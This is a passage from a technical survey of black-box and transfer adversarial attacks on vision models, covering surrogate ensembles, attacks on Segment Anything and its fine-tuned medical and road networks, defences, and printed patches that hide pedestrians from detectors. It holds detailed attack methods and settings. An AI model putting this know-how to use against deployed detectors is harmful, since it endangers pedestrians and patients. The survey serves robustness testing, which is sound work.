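The same drop in a class's IoU can come from missed pixels or from false ones. If an image has 1,000 pedestrian pixels, and the attacked network finds 200 of them and labels 100 other pixels "pedestrian", the IoU is 200 / (1,000 + 100), or 0.18. If it finds 800 but also labels 3,400 road pixels "pedestrian", the IoU is 800 / (1,000 + 3,400), again 0.18.

Yu and colleagues therefore counted hidden changes, invented changes and wrongly labelled changes separately. On one dataset, a white-box attack cut EGMSNet's score by 97% but hid only 2.5% of the real changes the network had detected before the attack. The network still detected the rest, but labelled almost all of them with the wrong land cover.

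They also caution that a class's relative drop means little if the class is rare or the network could barely recognize it to begin with. A class that falls from an IoU of 0.02 to 0.01 has lost half its score, and one that stays at 0.02 isn't robust. A table for each victim could have one row per class, with these columns:

| Column | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Number of pixels, and of images that contain the class | shows whether the result rests on a few objects |
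| Clean IoU, attacked IoU and IoU with the noise control | separates the attack from an already weak class and from ordinary noise |
| Share of true pixels missed, clean and attacked | measures how much of the class disappears |
| False pixels per image, clean and attacked | measures how much of the class the network invents |
| Most common wrong label for the missed pixels | distinguishes a pedestrian labelled "rider" from one labelled "road" |

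## Using several surrogates and a few queries

Attacking several surrogates at once makes a tester less dependent on picking the right one. If the tester can also send a few images to the victim model, the model's outputs help decide how much weight to give each surrogate. In the published tests, adding surrogates improved most attacks, and the victim's outputs mattered most when the attack aimed for a chosen label.

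### Adding perturbations together

The simplest method is to compute a perturbation on each surrogate and sum the results. Xie and colleagues did this with four DAG perturbations, two from Faster R-CNN detectors and two from FCN segmentation networks. The victim was an R-FCN detector with a ResNet-101 backbone, which none of the surrogates used. The table gives its mAP on 110 VOC images.

| Perturbation from | mAP | Points lost |
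|---|---|---|
| None | 80.20 | – |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | 76.00 | 4.20 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 74.50 | 5.70 |
| FCN, AlexNet | 77.09 | 3.11 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 73.86 | 6.34 |
| Sum of all except the AlexNet FCN | 65.23 | 14.97 |
| Sum of all four | 64.52 | 15.68 |

The four separate losses add up to 19.35 points, so the summed perturbation kept about 81% of their combined effect. Xie and colleagues suggest that different architectures produce roughly orthogonal perturbations, meaning that one network hardly responds to a perturbation made for another. The surrogates' own scores fit this idea, since each still fell below 6 when all four perturbations were present.

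The summed perturbation is also larger than the ones it combines. Its average size was 0.0040 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.0029 for the perturbation from the VGG-16 FCN, the best single surrogate. Enlarging that single perturbation by 38% to match would lower the victim's score by about 9 points if damage grew in proportion to size, or about 12 if it grew with the square of size. The measured drop from the summed perturbation was 15.68, so size probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but 110 images are too few to be sure.

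A direct control would be to enlarge the best single perturbation until its RMS size matches the sum's, then test both. Shrinking the sum instead is riskier, because the sum's RMS size is only about 0.6 out of 255 and rounding could erase it. Shuffling the sum shows that noise of the same size is harmless, but it doesn't show that one pattern at greater strength would do less damage than four patterns together.

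### One loss for several surrogates

Added perturbations can exceed a fixed budget, and clipping them may remove what made each one work. EBAD avoids this by optimizing a single perturbation on all surrogates. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, minimize

α₁*L*₁(*x*′, *y*\*) + α₂*L*₂(*x*′, *y*\*) + … + α_N*L*_N(*x*′, *y*\*),

where *y*\* is the output the attacker wants, *L*ᵢ is the training loss of surrogate *i* and αᵢ is its weight. PGD keeps the result within the budget. For an untargeted attack, *y* replaces *y*\* and PGD raises the sum.

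Equal weights work badly for detectors because their losses have different scales. YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times that of Faster R-CNN, so it dominated the gradient. At 10/255 on VOC, the attack gave the chosen object the chosen label on 91.5% of images for YOLOv3 but only 27.9% for Faster R-CNN. EBAD therefore sets the starting weights to

αᵢ = (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*_N) / (*N* · *L*ᵢ).

With losses of 1 for Faster R-CNN and 60 for YOLOv3, the weights are 61/2 = 30.5 and 61/120 ≈ 0.51, so each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the total. Balancing raised the success rate to 71.1% on Faster R-CNN and lowered it only to 85.7% on YOLOv3.

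All of EBAD's surrogates are detectors or segmentation networks, but a classifier's loss could be added to the same sum. In an untargeted attack, the formula would give a classifier that is 99% confident in the right label, and so has a loss of about 0.01, 80 times the weight of a detector with a loss of 0.8. Once the attack fooled the classifier, its loss would grow and, with that weight, dominate the sum. Recomputing the weights during the attack, or balancing the sizes of the gradients, would avoid this. Adding more classifiers alone may also help little. In the dispersion-reduction tests, attacking three classifiers together was hardly better than attacking only VGG-16.

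### Adjusting the weights from the victim's answers

EBAD can then tune the weights for each image:

1. Compute a perturbation with the balanced weights and send the attacked image to the victim.
2. Stop if the attack succeeds. Otherwise, raise and lower one weight by a fixed step, and compute a new perturbation for each setting.
3. Send the new images and keep the weight that gives the lowest victim loss.
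4. Move on to the next surrogate's weight and repeat until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two surrogate losses are rescaled so that both weights start at 1. The first image gives a victim loss of 2.0, and the label doesn't change. With a step of 0.2, the attacker tries weights of (1.2, 1) and (0.8, 1), which give victim losses of 1.6 and 2.3. After these three queries, the attacker sets the first weight to 1.2, which gave the lowest loss. The next round tries (1.2, 1.2) and (1.2, 0.8).

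PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so at any step the weights matter only for pixels where the surrogates' gradients have opposite signs. Suppose two surrogates' gradients at one pixel are 0.50 and −0.55. If both weights are 1, the sum is −0.05, and PGD raises the pixel's value to reduce the loss. If the first weight is 1.2 instead, the sum is 0.05, and PGD lowers the pixel's value.

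The weight search comes from an earlier paper on attacking classifiers, *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022). Classifiers mostly share the same cross-entropy loss, so their losses are similar in scale and balancing them matters less.

### Success by number of surrogates and queries

The next table shows EBAD's success rate at imposing a chosen label on 500 VOC images, with perturbations limited to 10/255. Results are averaged over five victim models, RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor and DETR. With a single surrogate, there are no relative weights to adjust, so that row measures plain transfer.

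| Surrogates | Weights | Queries | Average success | Success on DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | – | none | 28.7% | 10.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | equal | none | 9.8% | 5.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | balanced | none | 27.9% | 12.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | equal at first | up to 5 | 24.2% | 15.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | balanced at first | up to 5 | 48.7% | 29.0% |
| The same and FCOS | balanced at first | up to 5 | 57.4% | 38.0% |
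| The same and Grid R-CNN | balanced at first | up to 5 | 66.3% | 49.6% |
| The same and SSD | balanced at first | up to 5 | 67.7% | 53.2% |

Without queries, adding YOLOv3 as a second surrogate did not raise the average success rate even with balanced weights, and with equal weights it cut the rate by two thirds. The apparent gain from using two surrogates instead of one therefore comes from the queries. Balancing still matters, because the balanced pair without queries matched the success rate of the context-aware attack with up to five queries (27.2%).

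As with the context-aware attack, part of the gain from queries may come from extra attempts. The paper has no control to measure this effect, such as sending five perturbations with randomly chosen weights. Cai and colleagues saw the largest gain in the first two queries and little improvement as the number approached ten.

The segmentation tests used Cityscapes and a budget of 8/255. The goal of the targeted attack was to give every pixel of the class that covered most of the image, such as road, one unlikely label, such as building. All surrogates had ResNet-50 backbones. The table gives the share of those pixels that got the target label, averaged over PSPNet and DeepLabv3.

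| Surrogates | Queries | ResNet-50 victims | ResNet-101 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 37.1% | 8.9% |
| 2 | none | 50.1% | 11.4% |
| 5 | none | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 83.3% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 20 | 90.9% | 69.4% |

Queries helped untargeted attacks much less, because two surrogates without queries already reduced the ResNet-101 victims' average mIoU from 77.7 to 8.5. Adding 20 queries reduced it to 3.2. A tester who only wants to know whether a segmentation network is fragile can often skip the queries.

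Adding surrogates that share a backbone is a poor substitute for matching the victim's backbone. On VOC, without queries, one FCN with a ResNet-101 backbone reduced the two ResNet-101 victims to 24.8 and 26.0 mIoU, and six surrogates with ResNet-50 backbones reduced them to 24.3 and 24.6. Twenty queries improved the six-surrogate attack to 18.1 and 17.6, but the random-scaling attack of Gu and colleagues reached 12.3 and 13.6 with a single ResNet-50 DeepLabv3 and no queries. Six surrogates with the victims' backbone and 20 queries reached 4.0 and 3.3.

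The surrogates' tasks also matter when the attack aims for a chosen label. On Cityscapes, perturbations crafted on two detectors rarely made a segmentation network predict that label, and those crafted on two segmentation networks almost never made a detector predict it. A joint attack on all four surrogates had a success rate of 60% to 70% on both victims at 10/255. Untargeted attacks transfer between tasks more easily, as the BDD100k results showed, so a tester who needs only an untargeted attack may not need surrogates for both tasks.

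### Evolutionary search from a transferred start

GARSDC, introduced in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, uses far more queries. Instead of adjusting a few weights, it edits the perturbation itself with a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly changes candidates and keeps the better ones:

1. Compute one perturbation on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 and one on an SSD with a VGG-16, in 20 steps each. These form the starting population.
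2. Pick a small random patch of the perturbation and divide it into four parts.
3. In each part, copy values from the better candidate into the worse one and change some values at random.
4. Score the candidates with the victim's answers, keep the improvements and repeat, with smaller patches as the queries add up.

The score rewards changing the labels of correct boxes and preserving false ones. An attack that only suppresses a correct box may fail because a neighbouring box takes its place. For each box, the score subtracts the confidence in its current class from the highest confidence in any other class. If a correct box has 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", the difference is −0.5. If the attack changes these to 0.3 and 0.4, the difference rises to +0.1 and the label becomes "cat".

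With a perturbation budget of about 13/255 and at most 4,000 queries per image, GARSDC reduced ATSS's mAP on part of COCO from 54 to 4, using an average of 1,837 queries. YOLOX's mAP fell only from 52 to 23, with an average of 2,691 queries. The paper's abstract reports a reduction in queries "by about 1000 times", but its results show about 1,000 fewer queries than an earlier attack, a reduction of roughly 29%.

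Using more varied starting perturbations helped the attack. On GFL, using both starts instead of only one from a ResNet cut the average number of queries from 3,037 to 1,838 and the final mAP from 18 to 16. The results table doesn't give scores for the starting perturbations alone, so it can't be used to separate the damage caused by transfer from the damage caused by the search.

EBAD needs far fewer queries than GARSDC, though the comparison is loose because EBAD had more surrogates and the budgets may differ. In a test by Cai and colleagues, EBAD's vanishing attack with five surrogates reduced ATSS's mAP to 0 in ten queries. EBAD does much of its computation before each query. With five detector surrogates, each query took about one second on one graphics card.

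### What access each attack needs

Later papers are inconsistent about whether GARSDC is a surrogate or a white-box attack, and Yahn and colleagues class EBAD as white-box because its weight search uses the victim's loss. The original methods require the following:

| Attack | From the surrogates | From the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Summed perturbations | weights and gradients | nothing |
| EBAD without queries | weights and gradients | nothing |
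| EBAD with queries | weights and gradients | whether the attack succeeded, and a loss value for each image |
| GARSDC | weights and gradients for the starting perturbations | boxes with confidences for several classes, usually thousands of times |
| White-box attack | nothing | weights and gradients |

EBAD and GARSDC are black-box attacks because neither computes gradients through the victim, but the full version of each does query it. EBAD's need for a loss value is a limitation. A detector's training loss usually depends on raw predictions that a finished product doesn't return, and Cai and colleagues don't explain how an outsider would get the loss. An attacker could use a substitute computed from the final boxes, such as the confidence of the requested label, but that might guide the search less well. GARSDC has a similar problem with products that return only the top class for each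 box.

GARSDC's reported score of 6.0 mAP on DETR is hard to trace. The original paper's query tests cover six detectors but not DETR, which is attacked only with the starting perturbations. If the 6.0 comes from that attack, it measures transfer alone, and the 3,000 iterations listed beside it don't apply.

### EBAD's weak result on DETR

Yahn and colleagues list EBAD as lowering DETR's mAP from a clean score of 42.1 to 34.9, the weakest attack in their table for that detector. They credit the number to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, but the closest result there is a relative drop of 16.6%, which would leave an mAP of 35.1.

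If that is the source, the result is weak evidence of how EBAD performs when it can query its target. Nguyen and colleagues used a Faster R-CNN and a YOLOv3 as surrogates, sent the queries to a RetinaNet, and then tested the finished images on DETR, so the weights were never tuned for DETR. Adding FCOS and SSD as surrogates raised the drop to 25.5%.

mAP also doesn't match the attack's goal, because it covers every object in an image while EBAD tries to relabel only one. If each image has four objects and the attack relabels one of them in 53% of images, it changes about 13% of the objects. A moderate drop in mAP is therefore compatible with the 53.2% success rate that Cai and colleagues report for DETR with five surrogates. The mismatch may also explain why ten queries were no better than one in another test by Nguyen and colleagues, where Faster R-CNN was both a surrogate and the victim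 (22.6% against 23.6%).

Queries may be unnecessary for untargeted damage. Jayasundara and colleagues used none, and the perturbations they made on a single DINO detector did far more damage to DETR.

### Choosing surrogates and counting queries

Once the surrogates cover the victim's likely backbones, a tester can check whether a new surrogate would add anything by running the existing perturbations on it. If they already ruin its output, it probably responds to the same patterns as the current surrogates and will add little.

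Diverse surrogates help only if they bring the ensemble closer to the victim. When Cai and colleagues replaced YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR, success on DETR rose from 48% to 56% at 20/255. In the survey, replacing Faster R-CNN with GLIP, which has a Swin-T backbone, raised the loss of a Swin-T Grounding DINO from 5.8% to 8.0% but lowered DETR's from 16.6% to 12.5%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend diverse surrogates because four did better than two, but their test changed the number and the variety together. Leaving out one surrogate at a time and using it as a practice victim would separate the effects of number and variety without querying the real victim.

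The tester should report results without queries in a separate column, using one perturbation per image and fixing all settings in advance. For attacks with queries, the tester should give the success rate after each query, because a single rate "within ten queries" doesn't show how many images needed only one. A control with the same number of attempts but no feedback shows how much the feedback contributed. The report should also state whether the victim returned a label, a confidence score or a loss after each query.

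Papers also define "query" differently. Nguyen and colleagues count each gradient step of the white-box attack TOG as a query, whereas in EBAD a query is one finished image sent to the victim. Only the gradient steps require the victim's weights.

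## Segment Anything as the surrogate for models fine-tuned from it

Developers have used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), whose weights anyone can download, to build networks for medical scans, shadows, camouflaged animals and road maps. Someone with no access to such a network can compute perturbations on SAM and try them on the private network. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* and cut a medical network's score by 94%.

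### SAM's design

SAM outlines whatever object a user indicates, without naming its class. *Segment Anything* (2023) describes the model's three parts. The image encoder turns the picture into a grid of features, and the prompt encoder turns the user's click, box or rough mask into vectors. A small two-layer decoder then combines the features and vectors into a mask. The image encoder does not use the prompt, so it runs only once per image, and a user can try many prompts on the same picture with little extra computation.

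SAM's encoder is a vision transformer that takes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and outputs a grid of 64 by 64 cells. It started as a masked autoencoder (MAE), according to *Towards Segment Anything Model (SAM) for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023). SAM was then trained on 11 million images with 1.1 billion masks, according to *Zero-Shot Segmentation of Eye Features Using the Segment Anything Model (SAM)* (2023). Most developers could not collect that much data, so they keep the encoder and adapt it to their own images.

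### What fine-tuning changes

Adapters are small new layers that developers insert into the transformer and train while the original weights stay fixed. The small matrices that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains form a product, which it adds to a frozen weight matrix *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries. With a rank of 8, *A* is 8 by 768 and *B* is 768 by 8, so training changes only 12,288 numbers. The product *BA* also acts on only 8 of the 768 directions in the input features. A shift in a random direction has on average about 1% of its squared length in those 8 directions, and the rest passes through as it would in the public model. Real shifts aren't random, and small differences add up over many layers, so fine-tuning will usually weaken an attack more than this estimate suggests.

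The decoder changes much more than the encoder, because developers often train a new one from scratch. A perturbation that corrupts the public decoder's masks may exploit features that the new decoder does not use. An attack on the encoder's features, like the one on DINOv2, should degrade the masks from any decoder that relies on those features.

This advantage depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the task can do better by training a head for that task on the public encoder. Against the LoRA-tuned classifiers of Pulfer and colleagues, perturbations computed through a classification head reduced accuracy to 5–6%, less than half the accuracy that remained after the feature attack.

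### UMI-GRAT

In the study by Xia and colleagues, the attacker has the public SAM and the image to be perturbed, but doesn't know the private network's task, training data or weights, and sends it no queries. The researchers' attack, UMI-GRAT, begins with a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on most images. They computed it in advance from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,000 of SAM's training images, without using an ImageNet classifier.

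For each photograph, the method makes two modified copies of the current pattern. It makes the first by running five ordinary attack steps, and the second by adding the smallest change that moves SAM's features past a set distance. It then averages the two to get the new pattern, which should therefore work on many images and improve quickly when the attacker adapts it to a single image.

The other half of the method deals with gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient at a pixel is a product of one factor per layer, and fine-tuning changes those factors. Suppose two layers have factors of 2 and −0.5. Their product is −1, so the attacker lowers the pixel's value to raise the loss. If fine-tuning changes the second factor to 0.2, the product becomes 0.4, and lowering the pixel's value reduces the private network's loss.

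The attacker can't know these changes, so UMI-GRAT simulates them with random noise. At each step it tries to increase the size of

*d*ₘ + (ε₁*d*₁ + … + εₘ₋₁*d*ₘ₋₁) / (*m* − 1),

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between the attacked and clean features after module *i* of the encoder, *m* is the number of modules, and each εᵢ is random. A perturbation that keeps working under this noise should depend less on the public model's exact gradients.

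To attack a particular image, UMI-GRAT adds the universal pattern and a one-step correction that moves the image's average features towards those of natural photographs. It then takes ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 10/255.

### Results on the fine-tuned networks

The medical network used LoRA and the other two used adapters, and all three had new decoders. In the table, Dice measures the overlap between predicted and true organs in CT scans. The balanced error rate averages the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so a higher rate means more damage. The last three columns give a structural similarity score on three datasets of camouflaged objects. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, and ILPD attacks intermediate features. Every attack used SAM as its surrogate.

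| Attack | Organs: Dice | Shadows: error rate | COD10K | CAMO | CHAMELEON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 | 0.847 | 0.896 |
| Momentum | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| Momentum and input diversity | 34.51 | 4.39 | 0.435 | 0.395 | 0.416 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.414 | 0.372 | 0.402 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.366 | 0.310 | 0.327 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.329 | 0.332 |
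| UMI-GRAT with ILPD | 3.52 | 15.56 | 0.349 | 0.321 | 0.315 |

UMI-GRAT's advantage is large on CT scans and shadows, which look least like SAM's training images. On camouflaged objects, a plain momentum attack does nearly as well, and ILPD does slightly better on two of the three datasets. The ninefold rise in errors on shadows is less severe than it sounds, because a network that labelled everything "no shadow" would have a balanced error rate of 50. Combining UMI-GRAT with PGN, which computes gradients from several samples, raised the rate further, to 33.98.

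The gradient correction accounts for nearly all the gain on CT scans. Adding only the correction to the momentum attack lowered Dice from 40.83 to 6.34, while adding only the universal start lowered it to 37.54. An attacker could skip the 20,000-image preparation and lose little on this task. On shadows, using both parts worked better than using either alone, with error rates of 8.07 for the correction, 4.72 for the start and 12.46 for both.

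Qin, Wang and colleagues repeated the shadow test in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) and got a similar error rate for UMI-GRAT (11.96). They also tested SAM-Road, which maps roads in satellite images, and Grounded SAM, which segments objects that a user describes in words. SAM-Road appears to be their example of a fully fine-tuned encoder, and Grounded SAM of an unchanged one.

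| Attack at 10/255 | SAM-Road: recall | Grounded SAM: mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 51.3 |
| Attack-SAM, on the whole public SAM | 47.1 | 46.4 |
| Momentum, on the encoder | 34.1 | 42.1 |
| UMI-GRAT, on the encoder | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| VeSCA, on the encoder | 20.0 | 28.9 |

Attacking the whole public SAM did the least damage to both networks, perhaps because the perturbations fit a decoder that the victims don't use. Attack-SAM is also a simpler attack than the others, which may explain part of the gap.

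VeSCA, Qin and colleagues' attack, computes 16 perturbed versions of each image and outputs a random mixture of some of them. It also pulls the image's features towards the average of 40 SAM training images, which about doubled the error rate on shadows. The paper's headline improvement of 12.7% over earlier attacks corresponds to 2.9 points of recall on SAM-Road. Some of this small lead may come from longer optimization, because VeSCA takes many more attack steps than UMI-GRAT's ten.

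SAM-Road lost 66% of its recall to UMI-GRAT despite full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had protected the victims well in Pulfer and colleagues' classifier tests, but those tests used much fainter perturbations. Grounded SAM lost only 36%, even though its encoder matches the surrogate exactly. In such systems, a separate detector usually gives SAM a box, which may keep the mask near the object even after the perturbation damages the features.

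### Compared with unrelated segmentation networks

UMI-GRAT lowered the medical network's score about as much as attacks transferred between two ordinary segmentation networks with the same backbone, which caused losses of 93% to 95% in the tests by Jia and colleagues. A plain momentum attack caused a loss of 50%, slightly less than the 52% to 61% those tests found between ResNets of different depths. A public encoder therefore makes very strong transfer possible, but an ordinary attack may not achieve it. The comparison is rough because the attacks on the ordinary networks used a smaller perturbation budget (8/255) and the medical test used Dice, which falls more slowly than IoU.

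Even within the SAM family, the attacker benefits from knowing the encoder's size. On 500 of SAM's training images, the largest SAM scored 2.25 mIoU against UMI-GRAT perturbations computed on that same model, 15.41 against those computed on the smallest SAM and 28.67 against those computed on the middle one. Xia and colleagues give no clean scores for this test.

No study in this section directly compares SAM with an unrelated surrogate, such as an ImageNet classifier, by using each to attack the same SAM-derived network. Several include attack methods first designed for classifiers, but they compute the perturbations on SAM, so their results don't show how well classifiers work as surrogates.

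### Attacks that work for any prompt

A perturbation that ruins the mask for one click may fail when the user clicks elsewhere or draws a box. An attacker can avoid this dependence on the prompt by attacking only the image encoder, or can optimize the perturbation over many random prompts.

*Robust SAM* (Long, Xu et al., 2025) combines both ideas. It sets each channel of the encoder's output to zero in turn and measures how much the mask changes under a point prompt and under a box prompt. The attack then disrupts the channels that rank among the five most important for both. An attack counts as successful only if the attacked mask has an IoU below 0.5 with the clean one under both kinds of prompt. At 16/255 on COCO, the attack succeeded on 60.2% of images, compared with 35.7% for an attack optimized on boxes and 11.4% for one optimized on points. On SAM 2, SAM's successor, the rates were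 32.8%, 18.5% and 5.9%.

### SAM 2 and video

SAM 2 extends SAM to video. The user prompts it on the first frame, and the model follows the object using a memory of features from earlier frames. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DarkSAM, a universal attack designed for SAM, reduced SAM's score by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. They don't make clear whether they recomputed the perturbation on SAM 2 for this comparison. When they did recompute it in a later test, the attack was still fairly weak, so poor transfer can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the stored prompt and the memory help SAM 2 recover.

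The UAP-SAM2 attack makes objects resemble the background, pushes each frame's features away from their clean values, and makes the features of consecutive frames differ. It uses one pattern for all frames and videos, with a budget of 10/255. On YouTube videos with point prompts, it reduced SAM 2's mIoU to 37.0, compared with 67.5 for DarkSAM and 42.6 for an older universal attack. The advantage was smaller on some still images. On frames from the DAVIS dataset, mIoU was 48.45 under UAP-SAM2 and 48.56 under an attack designed for video segmentation.

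### SAM 3 and text prompts

SAM 3 accepts a noun phrase such as "yellow bus" and segments every matching object. It scores how well each candidate mask matches the phrase, then multiplies every score by a single estimate of whether the concept is present in the image. A candidate with a match score of 0.9 and a presence estimate of 0.9 gets 0.81, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. If an attack lowers the presence estimate to 0.5, the same candidate gets 0.45 and SAM 3 discards it.

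Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, call this presence estimate a critical weakness, but their ablation doesn't support treating it as the main one. Their full attack, which also disturbs the encoder's features and the mask shapes, reduced average mask precision on five datasets from 59.43 to 18.73 at 8/255. Targeting only the presence estimate instead of the combined score left precision at 57.34. Removing the feature term weakened the full attack more than removing any other term. Xia and colleagues' gradient-robust attack, recomputed on SAM 3 as a universal perturbation, reduced precision to 21.76, close to the full attack's result.

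Without being recomputed, the same perturbation also lowered the score of SAM 3.1, an updated version, from 45.75 to 13.66, a relative drop of 70%. On video, perturbing only the first 14 frames of a 15-frame clip reduced precision on the clean last frame from 53.94 to 43.58, presumably because SAM 3's memory still held damaged features. The attack's effect depended heavily on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, it barely reduced SAM 3's precision on still images, which remained at 56.73.

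Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, optimize one pattern against text, point and box prompts together. For each type, they attack the prompt that makes the detector most confident. The table shows SAM 3's mIoU at 10/255. The point and box rows are averages over three datasets, while the text row uses one.

| Prompt | Video: clean | Video: attacked | Images: clean | Images: attacked |
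|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 68.5 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 0.1 |
| Point | 74.7 | 7.5 | 73.8 | 0.4 |
| Box | 83.9 | 35.3 | 87.6 | 5.4 |

Box prompts were the hardest to defeat, which fits the Grounded SAM result. The researchers also found that the attack transfers between SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and the smaller EfficientSAM3, but warn that it may not transfer to SAM, SAM 2 or ordinary segmentation networks.

The two SAM 3 studies disagree about UAP-SAM2. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced precision on images by 4%, while Zhou and colleagues found that it reduced mIoU by 86%. Wang and colleagues optimized every attack with about 200 updates on 100 images, whereas Zhou and colleagues made 15 passes over 1,500 frames with a slightly larger perturbation budget. The 4% figure probably reflects an undertrained baseline attack more than the robustness of SAM 3.

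### Defences and their cost

Long and colleagues retrained parts of SAM on adversarial images from VOC. In their own method, they write the weights of the encoder's last convolutional layers as a product *UPV*ᵀ and train only the 512 diagonal values in *P*. The other rows use common fine-tuning schemes instead. All values are mIoU, and the second column uses their cross-prompt attack.

| What they retrained | VOC, attacked | VOC, clean, point | VOC, clean, box | SAM's own data, clean, box |
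|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 | 53.5 | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| Encoder and decoder | 8.7 | 23.4 | 38.2 | 8.6 |
| Adapters | 25.3 | 62.7 | 57.9 | 49.4 |
| LoRA | 27.0 | 66.5 | 63.4 | 58.0 |
| 512 values | 35.0 | 71.3 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

Retraining 512 values gave the most robustness with the smallest loss of performance on clean images, but the score on clean images from SAM's own dataset still fell by a fifth. Clean scores for point prompts on VOC rose, perhaps because a click is ambiguous and the training led SAM to select whole VOC objects. Retraining the most weights worked worst, which Long and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

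For SAM 3, Wang and colleagues froze the encoders and retrained only the later layers on clean and attacked images. The clean score rose slightly to 60.62, but the original perturbation still reduced it to 20.84. A perturbation recomputed for the retrained model reduced it only to 32.28, so the recomputation evidently missed stronger perturbations. Prompting SAM 3 with several phrasings of the same concept and combining the outputs failed as a defence because it lowered the clean score to 16.55.

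### Testing a network tuned from a public encoder

1. Identify the encoder's version and size. Before comparing its weights with the public ones, merge any LoRA matrices into the original weights.
2. Compute perturbations on the public encoder with a momentum attack and with the gradient-robust loss, at 4/255, 8/255 and 10/255.
3. Run the same feature loss on an unrelated public network, with equal steps and RMS change. The extra damage from the matching encoder estimates the risk that comes from reusing public weights.
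4. Measure how far the features move in the public encoder and in the tuned one. If they move much less in the tuned encoder, fine-tuning has weakened the transfer. If they move equally but the masks survive, the decoder is tolerating the damage.
5. For a network that takes prompts, score points, boxes and text separately, using prompts that played no part in the attack. For video, perturb every frame in one test and only the first few in another.
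6. Before choosing a fine-tuning method for its robustness, train the same network with LoRA, adapters and full fine-tuning on the same data. Compare their clean scores and their scores under a white-box attack.

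## From test scores to vehicles and robots

A perturbation can sharply lower a detector's mAP on saved photographs without changing how a vehicle drives. To affect driving, the perturbation must reach the network, survive image processing, work on enough consecutive frames, get past tracking and other sensors, and alter the planned path in time to affect the vehicle's motion. Researchers have measured most of these steps separately. They mostly crafted the perturbations on detectors and robot models, so the effect of a perturbation crafted on an ImageNet classifier on a moving vehicle has to be inferred from several studies.

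### Getting the perturbation into the image

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes digital attacks, which change the image after the camera has taken it, from physical attacks, which change the object beforehand. Full-image perturbations are digital. To use one against a moving car, an attacker must alter the images between the camera and the network, for example with malicious software on the car's computer. Someone with that access could also freeze or replace the picture, so a subtle perturbation is useful mainly for avoiding notice. Digital attacks are more realistic against services that accept uploaded images.

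Speed is another obstacle. A camera running at 20 frames a second gives an attacker 50 milliseconds to perturb each frame, and the slower attacks in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues took far longer. An attacker would need a universal pattern or a trained generator.

The perturbation must then survive the vehicle's own image processing. Resizing and JPEG compression had mixed effects in the earlier single-image tests. Video compression also predicts each frame from its neighbours, so a tester should run perturbed frames through the vehicle's actual encoder and resizing steps before scoring them.

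An attacker using a printed patch needs no access to the vehicle's or robot's computer, but the patch must still work after printing and under changing light, distance and viewing angle, and it covers only part of the scene. It also has no perturbation budget, so a score at 8/255 can't be converted into a score for a patch. Lian and colleagues compare 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors in a driving simulator, using the same weather and camera position for every attack. Their attack success rate is the same measure as the relative drop.

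### Printed patches from one detector to another

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* introduces TriPatch, whose loss trains a patch to lower the confidence of "person" boxes, push them off the person and interfere with non-maximum suppression. The paper tests transfer between eight detectors, including YOLOv2, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN, on two datasets. Clean mAP is 100 by construction, and the patches reduced it to below 45 in all 112 combinations of different detectors.

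The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which axis lists the attacked detectors. According to the text, patches made on YOLOv9 left Faster R-CNN at 32.75 mAP on the INRIA pedestrian images, and patches made on Faster R-CNN left YOLOv9 at 14.83. The table's labels swap these two numbers. The text is probably right, because under its reading Faster R-CNN is the hardest detector to fool on INRIA with every patch except its own, and it was also the hardest to fool with most of the older attacks in the paper.

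The printed TriPatch was 24 centimetres square, and volunteers wore it 0.5 to 1.5 metres from the camera. Those distances may be realistic for a door camera, but a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so it has to detect people from much farther away.

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) print a pattern over most of a garment to target cameras mounted high up, such as on a roadside pole. The table shows recall, the percentage of people the detector still found, for patches made on YOLOv2.

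| Patch | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 92.00 | 96.65 | 95.43 |
| T-SEA | 95.43 | 97.62 | 94.67 |
| NatPatch | 98.29 | 96.97 | 98.29 |
| AdvReal | 82.86 | 85.88 | 92.57 |
| AdvSerial | 63.81 | 67.05 | 92.38 |

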